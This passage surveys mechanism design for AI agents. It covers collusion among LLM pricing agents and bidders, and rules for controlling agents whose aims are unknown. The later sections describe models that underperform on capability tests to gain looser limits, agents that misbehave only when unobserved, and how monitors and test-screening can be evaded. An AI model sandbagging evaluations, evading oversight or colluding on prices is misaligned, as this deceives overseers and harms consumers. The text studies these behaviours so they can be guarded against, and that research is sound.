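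A platform can sometimes steer owners by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose two owners must choose whether their agents will communicate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both choose language, owner 1 gets 5 and owner 2 gets 3. If both choose the structured format, those payoffs are swapped. If their choices differ, each loses 2. The platform promises owner 1 a bonus of 6 if it chooses language and owner 2 doesn't. Owner 1 would then get 4 from a mismatch, more than the 3 it could get by switching to the structured format, so it chooses language whatever owner 2 does. Owner 2 then does best to choose language too, so the platform never pays the bonus. Both remedies need someone who controls the tools or can credibly promise to pay, and Madmon and Tennenholtz note that open-source and decentralised networks of agents often have no such authority.

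## Can participants defeat the rules together or under false names?

Strategy-proofness protects a mechanism against a participant who acts alone, under one name, in a single round. Someone who cannot gain by lying on their own may still gain by working with a partner, opening a second account, or influencing how rivals act in later rounds. Software agents make these tactics easier, because an owner can copy an agent for almost nothing and run it in the same market thousands of times.

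### Losing bidders who win together

A seller offers two items, X and Y, in a VCG auction, where each bidder pays for the loss their presence causes the others. Ruth wants only the pair and values it at 2. Sam wants only X and Tom wants only Y, and each values his item at 0.5. Ruth bids truthfully throughout.

| Sam's and Tom's bids | Winner | Payments | Sam's gain | Tom's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
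| 0.5 and 0.5 (the truth) | Ruth | Ruth pays 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 0.5 | Sam and Tom | Sam pays 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 2 | Sam and Tom | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the others could get at most 2 without Sam, whether Ruth wins the pair or Tom wins Y. With Sam, Tom still gets an item he claims to value at 2, so Sam appears to do no harm and pays nothing. The same is true of Tom. The seller's revenue falls from 1 to 0, and the items' value to their winners falls from 2 to 1. Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom used an auction much like this one to help explain why sellers rarely choose VCG.

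Sam does need to trust Tom. If Tom goes back to bidding 0.5, he still gets his item free, but Sam loses 1.

How much trust a bidding ring needs depends on the type of auction. In the earlier second-price auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, the top two bidders need little, because the second could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay more than the 7 the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, the ring's winner would want to bid just over 4, so the partner could take the item with a bid of 5 and gain 2. A reserve price also helps the seller. In the second-price auction, a reserve of 6 cuts the ring's saving from 3 to 1.

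Members of a bidding ring don't know one another's values, so each may exaggerate its own to be chosen as the winner. Preston McAfee and John McMillan showed in 1992 that a ring whose members cannot pay one another can do no better than have them submit identical bids. The item then goes to one of them at random.

A mechanism is group strategy-proof if no group can help at least one member and hurt none by misreporting together. A weaker version rules out only joint lies that make every member better off. The second-price auction meets the weaker version, because only one member of a group can win. It fails the stronger one, because the bidder with value 7 can bid 0 without losing anything and save the winner money. The VCG auction above fails both versions.

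Neither version covers groups whose members pay one another. Andrew Goldberg and Jason Hartline showed in 2005 that, when each type is a single number, the designer can protect against such groups essentially only by offering each participant a price fixed in advance. With one item for sale, the seller would have to choose which bidder may buy it before seeing any bids. If two bidders' values are uniform on $[0,1]$, allocating the item then creates an expected value of at most 1/2, compared with 2/3 in a second-price auction.

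### One bidder with several names

Suppose Sam and Tom are the same person, who values each item at 0.5 and the pair at 1. This bidder would have to pay 2 to win the pair under one name, but can get both items free, and gain 1, by using two names and bidding 2 under each. The seller sees the same bids as before, and there is no partner who might break a promise.

A mechanism is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by entering under several names. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved in 2004 that no auction in which people can bid on combinations of items is both false-name-proof and always efficient. They also showed that VCG is false-name-proof if an extra bidder adds less to the total value when more bidders are already taking part. The example violates this condition because Sam's bid of 2 adds nothing if Ruth is the only other bidder, but adds 2 if Tom has also bid 2.

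The seller could make false names useless by selling X and Y only as a pair in a second-price auction. An extra bid could then only raise the bidder's own price. But if Sam and Tom really were two people who each valued one item at 1.9, the pair would go to Ruth, who values it at 2, although the two items are worth a total of 3.8 to Sam and Tom.

False names also defeat rules that limit exaggeration. In the earlier example of three labellers with formality weights of −1, 0.5 and 3, the median prevented the first labeller from making the model informal by exaggerating. But if that labeller also reports −1 from two extra accounts, the median becomes −1 and the model becomes informal.

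Software can automatically open and run several accounts, which a person would have to do by hand. A designer can charge for each name. In the auction, a fee above 0.5 would make the two-name trick unprofitable, but it would also keep out an honest bidder who wants one item worth 0.5. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues to give agents persistent cryptographic identities that nobody can forge. A designer could use these to verify that two messages came from the same agent, but not that two agents have different owners. To stop false names, the designer must also link each agent to a person or firm and limit how often each owner may enter.

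### How high prices can last without an agreement

Participants who meet repeatedly may be able to defeat the rules without an agreement or a second name. Suppose two sellers each have a cost of 1 per unit and set prices simultaneously in every period. A hundred customers each buy from one of them or from neither. The profits below come from the demand model used in most of this section's experiments.

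| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 and 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 and 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.66 and 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

If the sellers met only once, the equilibrium price would be 1.47, which we can call the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. Two separate sellers can sustain that price if each expects any cut to bring back 1.47 for good. A cut then gains 7.4 once and loses 11.5 in every later period. If a seller values each period's profit at $\delta$ times the profit of the period before, cutting does not pay when

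$$7.4 \le 11.5\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which requires $\delta$ to be at least 0.39.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to a rival who notices a cut only with probability $\rho$. The expected loss shrinks to $11.5\rho$ per period, so if the rival notices one cut in ten, $\delta$ must be at least 0.87. High prices are also harder to sustain with more sellers. With four sellers who notice every cut, the minimum $\delta$ rises from 0.39 to 0.56, because a seller who undercuts can take customers from three rivals.

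The calculation shows only that high prices can last. Charging 1.47 forever is also an equilibrium, so researchers have to run the agents to find out what happens.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested pricing programs that used a simple method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every price, given the prices in the previous period, and updates it by trial and error. Pairs of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and this punishment faded over several periods as prices rose again. But the programs needed very long training, and competitors could exploit them. Other researchers have since argued that some results of this kind occur because the programs stopped experimenting too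 early.

### Language models that set prices

Language models do not need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave two GPT-4 agents the same kind of market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit from the previous 100 periods, and wrote notes for its next turn. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they didn't mention the rival's technology, the demand formula or any form of cooperation.

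Fish and colleagues compared two prompts in 21 runs each. One included an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Over the last 50 periods, prices averaged 1.69 with the second prompt. With the first, they were substantially higher, sometimes above 1.92, and total profit was close to a monopolist's. In February 2026, two GPT-5.2 agents given the first prompt still set prices averaging 1.79.

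When asked, agents with either prompt always answered that undercutting usually sells more, so the second prompt did not work by supplying that fact. An agent's written plans can, however, affect what it charges. When Fish and colleagues replaced some agents' notes with a plan to avoid a price war, the next price rose by 0.039. Plans to undercut lowered it by 0.038. These effects are only about 5 per cent of the gap between cost and the monopoly price.

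The same problem can arise in auctions. Fish and colleagues ran repeated first-price auctions between two agents that valued the item equally. In a single auction, both should bid the full value and earn nothing. Agents earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average when the prompt stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6 per cent when it stressed that higher bids win more often.

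Sellers in these experiments could not talk. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let sellers talk. Their market had five buyers, who valued each lot of metal at \$100, and five sellers, who valued it at \$80. Both sides submitted prices for 30 rounds, and the price of each trade was halfway between the matched bid and ask.

| Sellers' situation | Average trade price |
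|---|---|
| No messages | \$87.71 |
| Messages | \$90.52 |
| Messages, with a warning that an overseer reads them | \$86.24 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive for high margins | \$96.26 |
| Messages, with both the warning and the pressure | \$96.16 |

Messages led sellers to ask for more and to set similar prices. Their effect on trade prices is less certain because the uncertainty ranges for the first two rows overlap. Pressure had a much clearer effect, and the overseer made almost no difference when sellers were under pressure. Despite the high prices, the sellers' total profit was lower with pressure alone (\$378) than without it (\$451), which suggests that they lost trades, although these estimates are also uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues treat \$90 as the competitive price, but with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price from \$80 to \$100 could clear this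 market.

### When high prices break down

Keppo and colleagues argue that such results depend on sellers being more alike than they are in real markets. Their main experiments used a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Two patient agents, each with a discount factor of 0.95, settled on a price of 1.80, which is 22 per cent above the competitive price. When one agent had a discount factor of zero, so that only the current period counted, that gap fell to 10 per cent. A vaguer instruction may have no effect, since the average price hardly changed when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit.

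Prices also depend on what sellers can observe. When only one of Keppo and colleagues' agents had access to its rival's past prices, prices were 7 per cent above the competitive level. In one typical run, the agent without this information held its price at about 1.60, and the other undercut it at 1.55.

The form of an agent's memory may also matter. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that chose a price each period from a full record, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and periodically chose a set of probabilities for different prices, moved towards the competitive price. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, but it shows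 that a regulator who inspects only the model and its prompt could miss what determines the price.

Adding sellers reduced the markup over the competitive price less than Keppo and colleagues' summary suggests. They compared every market with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, and reported increases of 36, 11 and 3 per cent for three, four and five sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers enter, so the last column below uses the competitive price for each number of sellers.

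| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

With five sellers, prices never settled. The table uses the lowest price in the final period, so 15 per cent is more likely to be too low than too high. With three sellers, the price reached exactly the monopoly level for a market of that size, 2.00, though agents might also easily agree on 2.00 because it is a round number.

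The evidence on shared models is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that a language model and a Q-learning program never settled on a common high price. But a 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one did almost as well as two large ones, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in German markets with two petrol stations, margins rose only after both stations had adopted pricing software.

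In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested mixtures more thoroughly, with four sellers and cheap models from four companies. The index in the table is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Sellers | Index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
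| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Mixing did not reliably lower profits. The index averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 when all sellers used one model, a difference that could be due to chance. No effect of mixing remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, even in the market with one seller of each kind, which looks much more competitive. GPT's figure is negative because its sellers charged so much that many customers bought nothing, not because they competed.

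Lee's results also cast doubt on whether threats keep these prices high. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. They adjusted their prices for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, they lowered their price in the next period only about one time in five. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. This looks more like a high starting price and slow adjustment than a well-planned cartel. Undercutting was also profitable in mixed markets, where DeepSeek sellers earned the most and Gemini sellers, which kept prices up, earned less than Claude sellers. An owner who noticed this would have a reason to switch to an agent that undercuts.

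High prices may be harder to disrupt when the agents use more capable models. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57 per cent more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 36 per cent when the agents differed in patience, and to 42 per cent when they had unequal access to data. Even then, prices were well above those that two identical agents charged in the main experiment, though each test was run only five times.

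### Warnings, penalties and new competitors

The easiest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, but results conflict. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, this instruction lowered the price set by two patient GPT-5-mini agents to 1.04, barely above cost. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning reduced high prices among DeepSeek-V3.1 agents but did not eliminate them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a written ban in a market where firms choose how much to produce. Even if a ban works, a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to include it in the prompt, and a regulator may be unable to check.

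Penalties change what is profitable, so they don't depend on an agent's obedience. Garra made agents expect to pay damages, following a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which damages grow with the overcharge. Such damages affect which price is best for an existing cartel, whereas a fixed fine may discourage a cartel from forming but doesn't affect its best price. In the two-seller market above, if each seller expects to repay three-quarters of what customers overpay, the most profitable common price falls from 1.92 to about 1.67, and each seller's gain from cooperating falls from 11.5 per period to about 0.7. If sellers expect to repay the whole overcharge, they gain nothing from raising the price above 1.47.

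With the more profitable prompt in Garra's experiment, expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level. Outside a laboratory, a regulator would have to estimate that level without knowing the firms' costs and demand, and the firms would have reasons to misreport both.

Adding another active seller that set prices at random worked even better in Garra's experiment, pushing prices below the competitive level for a market with such an entrant. But a regulator would need someone to run that seller. Regulators could also restrict access to rivals' data. Keppo and colleagues connect their findings to the US Department of Justice's case against RealPage, which targeted information-sharing between competitors. It is easier to restrict access to private data than to prices that customers need to see.

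Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested automatic enforcement. They published a list of possible sanctions and the conditions that trigger them. One program checked market results for evidence of collusion, and another imposed the listed sanctions and kept a permanent record. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of the 90 runs without controls and in 5.6 per cent of the 90 runs with enforcement.

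*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts other measures used against human cartels, including audits and leniency for members who report the others. Both sanctions and leniency require the authority to know who each participant is. If an owner can replace a punished agent with a copy under a new name, the penalty has to fall on the owner.

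## What can rules guarantee about an AI agent whose aims and abilities are unknown?

An auctioneer doesn't know what an item is worth to a bidder, but does know that bidders prefer to pay less and can only bid. A company that lets an AI agent run its servers knows less. It may not know what the agent's training has led it to pursue, what it can do or what it has found out. The agent acts as well as reports, so an honest report is of little use if the agent then does something the company doesn't want.

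In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) find the same difficulty when one AI system supervises others. A subordinate agent has read material that its supervisor hasn't, its parameters are hard to interpret, and it may show only part of its reasoning. They recommend that AI researchers borrow economists' tools for hidden information and hidden action. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) work out much of the theory this would need in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, which they call preliminary.

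### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

In this framework, an agent's type includes its preferences, the actions it can take, its beliefs about the world and the quality of the information it will receive. The agent first makes a report, which may be a literal answer, a score on a test before release or its conduct during a trial period. The designer then recommends an action for each observation the agent might make, and attaches a reward to each action. A reward of minus infinity represents a prohibition. Finally, the agent makes its private observation and acts.

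A model can hide abilities on a test but can't fake ones it lacks. Economists call this partial verification, which Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied in 1986. In the new framework, one type of model can pose as another only if it could pass every test the other could. A strong model can therefore pose as a weak one, but a weak model can't pose as a strong one. Tests don't prevent a model from misrepresenting its preferences in the same way, since a misaligned model can imitate a well-aligned one of the same ability.

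Models have underperformed on tests when a high score would have led to restrictions. Bergemann and colleagues point out that this pattern can arise without a model understanding its situation. If developers retrain the models they catch misbehaving, the remaining models will tend to be those that misbehave only when unobserved.

### Honesty and obedience together

The revelation principle still holds in this setting. In the direct mechanism, the agent reports honestly, receives only recommendations it can follow, and follows them. The proof needs the extra assumption that an agent able to pass more tests can also send at least as many messages. This ensures that a strong model that poses as a weak one in the direct mechanism could also have done so under the original rules.

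The designer has to deter lying and disobedience in combination, not just each one separately. Suppose a strong model can draft a change to a website or publish it, and a weak model can only draft. The designer wants only drafts, so it blocks publishing for models that score high on a test of ability. It doesn't block publishing for models that score low, since a weak model couldn't publish anyway. Drafting is worth 3 to the strong model and publishing is worth 5, so the strong model gains by scoring low on purpose and then publishing.

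| What the strong model does | Its payoff |
|---|---|
| Scores high and drafts | 3 |
| Scores low and drafts | 3 |
| Scores low and publishes | 5 |

The model gains 2 if it reports falsely and then disobeys. A false report gains it nothing if it then obeys, and after an honest report it has no way to disobey. The designer therefore has to block publishing after a low score too, even though a model that honestly scores low could not publish.

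Bergemann and colleagues also characterise the behaviour that rewards can produce when those rewards depend on the agent's report and action but not on the state of the world. Suppose a designer wants a trading agent to buy when it sees signs of rising prices and sell when it sees signs of falling prices. The table shows how much two possible agents value each action.

| | Signs of a rise: buy | Signs of a rise: sell | Signs of a fall: buy | Signs of a fall: sell |
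|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes buying | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Contrary agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

With a bonus of 5.5 for selling, the first agent still buys on signs of a rise, because 6 is more than 5.5, but now sells on signs of a fall. No bonus can make the contrary agent do both, because it will buy on signs of a rise only if buying pays at least 1 more than selling, and sell on signs of a fall only if selling pays at least 2 more than buying.

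The general test is a cycle condition. For any loop of observations, the total value to the agent must not rise if it responds to each observation with the action meant for the next. Rewards don't affect this comparison because the same actions occur either way. Swapping the two actions lowers the first agent's total from 6 to 5 but raises the contrary agent's from 2 to 5, which violates the condition.

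A second condition applies the same test to reports. Each type in a loop makes the next type's report and then does whatever suits it best, and again the total must not rise. The test covers only loops in which each type is able to make the next type's report. If every type has a different ability and the stronger can always pose as the weaker, no such loop exists, and the designer can get honest reports by offering a large enough reward for a high score. For a finite model, a computer can quickly check whether a given policy meets both conditions, but finding the best policy may be much harder.

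### How much freedom to allow

Many developers restrict what an agent may do instead of paying it. Suppose an agent sees how much a repair should cost, a number $\theta$ that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and chooses how much to spend, $a$. The designer loses $(a-\theta)^2$. The agent has a bias $b$ towards overspending and loses $(a-\theta-b)^2$, so it would like to spend $\theta+b$. The designer can't see $\theta$ and can only permit or forbid amounts. With a bias of 0.25, three simple rules give these results.

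| Rule | Designer's average loss |
|---|---|
| Always spend 0.5 | 1/12, or 0.083 |
| Spend any amount, with no upper limit | 0.0625 |
| Spend at most 0.75 | 1/24, or 0.042 |

Under full discretion, the agent always overspends by 0.25, so the loss is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. With a cap of 0.75, it still overspends by 0.25 when $\theta$ is below 0.5, which is half of cases. In the other half it spends 0.75, the average of the amounts needed in those cases, and the loss is only 0.021. The average loss under the cap is therefore 0.042. More generally, the best cap for a bias $b$ below 1/2 is $1-b$, and the loss is $b^2-\frac43b^3$. Once the bias reaches 1/2, giving the agent discretion is no better than fixing the amount.

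An imperfectly aligned agent can therefore be worth using. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Delegating every kind of problem to an AI system requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating particular kinds can make sense despite moderate misalignment if the system knows sufficiently more than its user.

If the designer doesn't know the agent's bias, and the agent can claim any bias, asking about it is pointless. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single cap does as well as any menu of permissions, as long as no possible bias is too large. That cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, the cap is 0.65 and the average loss is 0.054, compared with 0.042 for a known bias of 0.25. Under full discretion, the same uncertainty would double the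 loss from 0.0625 to 0.125.

Uncertainty about the agent's bias can even help when the average bias is high. Under the best cap, a known bias of 0.4 leads to a loss of 0.0747, but an even chance of 0.3 or 0.5 leads to a loss of 0.0726, because the cap limits the damage if the bias is 0.5 and the agent does better if it is 0.3. In their model, reducing uncertainty becomes more valuable as the average bias falls, since a better-aligned agent gets more freedom, which it could misuse.

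### When test results help

A designer can learn about an agent's bias from test results if bias and ability are related. Suppose two models are equally likely. The weaker one can spend up to 0.9 and the stronger one up to 1. One has a bias of 0.1 and the other a bias of 0.3. A designer who knew the agent's bias would set a cap of 0.9 for the less biased model and 0.7 for the more biased one, and would lose 0.0313 on average.

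| Which model is more biased | Cap after a low score | Cap after a high score | What the strong model does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weak one | 0.7 | 0.9 | Scores high | 0.0313 |
| The strong one | 0.9 | 0.7 | Scores low to get the looser cap | 0.0360 |
| The strong one | 0.78 | 0.78 | Has no reason to score low | 0.0332 |

When bias falls with ability, the designer does as well as if it could see the bias. The strong model has no reason to underperform, because that would tighten its cap, and the weak model would like the looser cap but can't pass the test. When bias rises with ability, the ideal caps would be looser for models that fail, so the strong model would have a reason to fail on purpose. The designer then can't do better with caps than setting the same one for every model, which makes the test useless.

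Bergemann and colleagues prove that, for a continuous range of abilities, a schedule of caps ensures honest scores if and only if a higher score never brings a tighter cap. If bias first rises and then falls with ability, the best schedule sets a single cap for models in an intermediate range and loosens it for models that demonstrate greater ability.

The designer has to know how bias and ability are related, which may be uncertain. If the designer wrongly believes that the weak model is the more biased one and sets caps of 0.7 and 0.9, the loss is 0.0393. The single cap of 0.78 loses 0.0332 whichever belief is right, so ignoring the test is safer unless the designer has good evidence of how they are related.

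The negative result also assumes that the designer can offer only permissions. The strong model with a bias of 0.3 gains about 0.051 from a cap of 0.9 instead of 0.7. If the designer could give it a reward worth slightly more than that for a high score, it would accept the tighter cap. A charge could even offset the bias. If the designer knew the bias was 0.25, charging 0.5 per unit spent would lead the agent to spend exactly $\theta$. This all assumes the designer has something to offer that the agent values.

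### Agents that check one another

With several agents, the designer can test reports that it can't verify. Suppose two agents inspect a program before release. Half of all programs are sound, and in those neither agent finds a fault. In a faulty program, exactly one agent finds the fault, and each is equally likely to be the one who does. Both agents want the program released regardless, but the designer wants it released only if it is sound. The designer uses peer scoring, which scores each agent's report against the other's.

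| Agent's report | Score if the other reports no fault | Score if the other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

An agent that found nothing thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other found nothing too. It expects a score of 5/9 if it reports honestly and 1/3 if it lies. An agent that found a fault knows the other found none, so it scores 1 if it reports honestly and 7/9 if it lies. The designer also cancels whatever an agent gains from a release and allows only the action that follows from the two reports. Only their scores then matter to the agents, and honesty always leads to the right decision.

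Bergemann and colleagues prove that such scores can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of if different types hold different beliefs about the other agents. The result resembles Crémer and McLean's side bets and has the same weaknesses. The designer must also know what each type wants and lose nothing by giving rewards.

Honest reporting is also only one of the possible equilibria. In the example, one agent could always report a fault while the other never does. Neither would gain by changing its own report, and the company would never release anything.

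According to Bergemann and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues used a related method to restore most of the accuracy a language model had lost when it was trained to deceive. They did this by training it on answers ranked by peer scores. An expert model predicts one participant's answer from another's, so the designer doesn't need to know the models' beliefs.

Rewards that depend on several agents' actions can also offset their biases. Suppose two agents each choose how much to spend, and one wants to overspend by exactly as much as the other wants to underspend, but the designer doesn't know the size of these biases. The scheme that Bergemann and colleagues propose then amounts to a penalty on the squared gap between the agents' choices. If the biases are 0.2 and −0.2 and the penalty is 4.5 times the squared gap, each agent misses $\theta$ by only 0.02. A larger penalty would bring them closer.

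If both agents want to overspend by 0.2, however, there is no gap to penalise, so both overspend by that amount. With biases of 0.3 and −0.1, they overspend by 0.12 and 0.08. The general scheme can handle other relations between the biases by calculating both from the gap and correcting each one, but only if the designer knows the exact relation and the biases have opposite signs.

A designer might instead put a weaker AI system in charge of a stronger one. Suppose the weaker system, the monitor, can't do the task but can detect the stronger agent's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor's own bias is 0.1, and the stronger agent's is either 0 or 0.3. The table gives the designer's average loss for three degrees of authority.

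| Chance that the agent is biased | Monitor accepts the agent or fixes spending at 0.5 | Monitor sets the agent's limits | Monitor sets the agent's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 50% | 0.0450 | 0.0330 | 0.0100 |

A monitor that controls rewards makes the agent overspend by 0.1 every time, which is the amount the monitor prefers. Using such a monitor is worthwhile only if the agent is likely enough to do worse without it. Bergemann and colleagues also construct a restricted menu of rewards that removes both the agent's bias and the monitor's, as long as the monitor's bias has a known upper limit. If the monitor misstates the agent's bias under this menu, the rewards lead the agent to take extreme actions that the monitor dislikes even more than the designer's ideal.

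This works only if the monitor judges the agent correctly. With extreme actions at 1.6 and −0.6, far enough out to deter this monitor, the designer loses 0.051 if the monitor mistakenly understates the agent's bias by 0.1. That loss is larger than any figure in the table.

### Hiding whether a task is a test

A misaligned agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a designer who cannot restrict or punish the agent but can control what it knows about its situation. The designer runs the agent through $N$ tests that look exactly like the real task and erases its memory after each one, so it never knows whether the current task is real.

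An aligned agent always takes the good action. A misaligned one gets $R$ from taking the bad action in real use, −1 from taking the good one, and nothing if the designer rejects it. Suppose the designer uses only agents that pass every test. Since the misaligned agent can't tell the tasks apart, it has to take the good action with the same probability $p$ each time. Its expected payoff is

$$p^N\big[(1-p)R-p\big],$$

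which is highest at $p=\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}$.

| Tests | Good action each time, $R=1$ | Passes every test, $R=1$ | Good action each time, $R=9$ | Passes every test, $R=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 82% | 13% |
| 50 | 49% | Almost 0 | 88% | 0.2% |

Adding tests makes the agent behave better in each one but also gives it more chances to reveal itself, and the second effect always outweighs the first. An agent that has a lot to gain from real use is harder to catch.

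Such an agent may still be worth using. Suppose $R=9$, and the designer gains 1 from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one. The designer can run a very large number of tests and set the pass mark slightly below 90 per cent. A misaligned agent then takes the good action almost 90 per cent of the time, in real use as well as in tests, and the designer gains nearly 0.8 on average.

The designer must commit to that policy in advance. If the designer profits from using a misaligned agent, it is tempted to do so regardless of the test results, and an agent that foresees this has no reason to behave. Chen and colleagues show that without commitment the designer can still screen out misaligned agents but can't profit from them.

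Instead of erasing the agent's memory, the designer could run a random number of tests. This works equally well in the long run if the designer can commit to the testing plan, but otherwise testing is useless. If there is a largest possible number of tests, a misaligned agent that has been through them all knows that the next task is real, and misbehaves. The designer therefore won't use the agent at that point unless already confident in it, and the same argument then applies to each earlier point in turn.

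An agent may notice clues about whether a task is real. Screening still works with enough tests if each clue has some minimum probability of appearing in them. A single clue that appears only in real use could defeat screening, because the agent could behave well until it saw it. The designer must also be able to simulate the task convincingly and judge how well the agent did it. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is easier for a mathematical proof than for long-term planning. They add that repeatedly running an agent with altered memories might be unethical if AI systems can have welfare.

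### Do AI systems have stable preferences?

These results assume that an AI agent acts as if it were maximising something. Bergemann and colleagues don't claim that it has desires. Its preferences might be whatever training has reinforced, or a compact description of consistent choices, which is how many economists treat human preferences. Bergemann and colleagues expect competition to make AI systems more consistent, since others could exploit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

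Some evidence supports this view. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger AI models chose more consistently between pairs of outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings of outcomes to the choices of seven models, with one ranking per model in each of four domains, such as countries and policies. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used to fit them.

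A ranking that fits a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to new ones. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used 100 graded series to vary the statements that models compared, and found the models less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues had suggested. Coherence seemed to depend more on how much a model reasoned than on its size.

Irrelevant details can also change a model's choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) asked 30 models to choose between short-term and long-term options in eight differently worded scenarios. The share of long-term choices moved by more than 20 percentage points for some models and hardly at all for others.

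For mechanism design, the most informative evidence is about when details such as the order of options affect a model's choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between investments. When one investment was better in every respect, the models always chose it, regardless of order, in 1,260 comparisons. When they had to choose between a higher return and a lower risk, the order determined the choice in 14 per cent of cases, rising to 42 per cent when the options were equally attractive to the model.

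Optimal mechanisms often leave participants nearly indifferent between telling the truth and lying, because a larger incentive would cost the designer more. An irrelevant detail is most likely to decide the outcome when an AI agent is nearly indifferent in this way. A designer should therefore make honesty better than lying by a clear margin, even if the theory requires only that it be no worse.

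*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's choices can come from different preference rankings on different occasions. Suppose a model ranks three options in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest. Each ranking is consistent, but the model prefers A to B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A, so its average preferences form a cycle, as majority votes can. Average preferences can also look stable while preferences differ between conversations, so rules that suit the average may fail in a particular conversation.

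*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty described its later actions substantially better than the preferences it stated. This favours mechanisms that use a record of an agent's behaviour as its report of what it wants.

### Do rewards and promises bind?

A bonus motivates an employee who wants money, but a reward in AI training is a signal that changes the model's parameters, and the trained model won't necessarily act to obtain more of it. The title *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* suggests the same problem, that models may reliably choose one outcome over another and still not work harder for it. Peer scoring and coupled rewards are therefore less dependable than permissions. A spending cap works whether or not the agent cares about rewards, provided the agent can't get around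 it.

A designer may have trouble committing to its own rules. AI companies publish policies that link test results to the conditions for releasing a model, and Bergemann and colleagues treat these policies as mechanisms. But a company that writes its own policy can usually revise it. In the example where the stronger model is more biased, the best rule ignores the score and sets the cap at 0.78. A designer that saw a high score would then want to tighten the cap to 0.7, and a model that expected this would deliberately score low.

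The designer can also learn from the agent's conduct after release and change its permissions. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to agents whose aims and abilities change over time. The designer can then reward good behaviour now with the prospect of more freedom later. Better monitoring gives the designer more options, but disclosing everything it reveals isn't always best. The results again assume that the designer commits to a response to each possible history.

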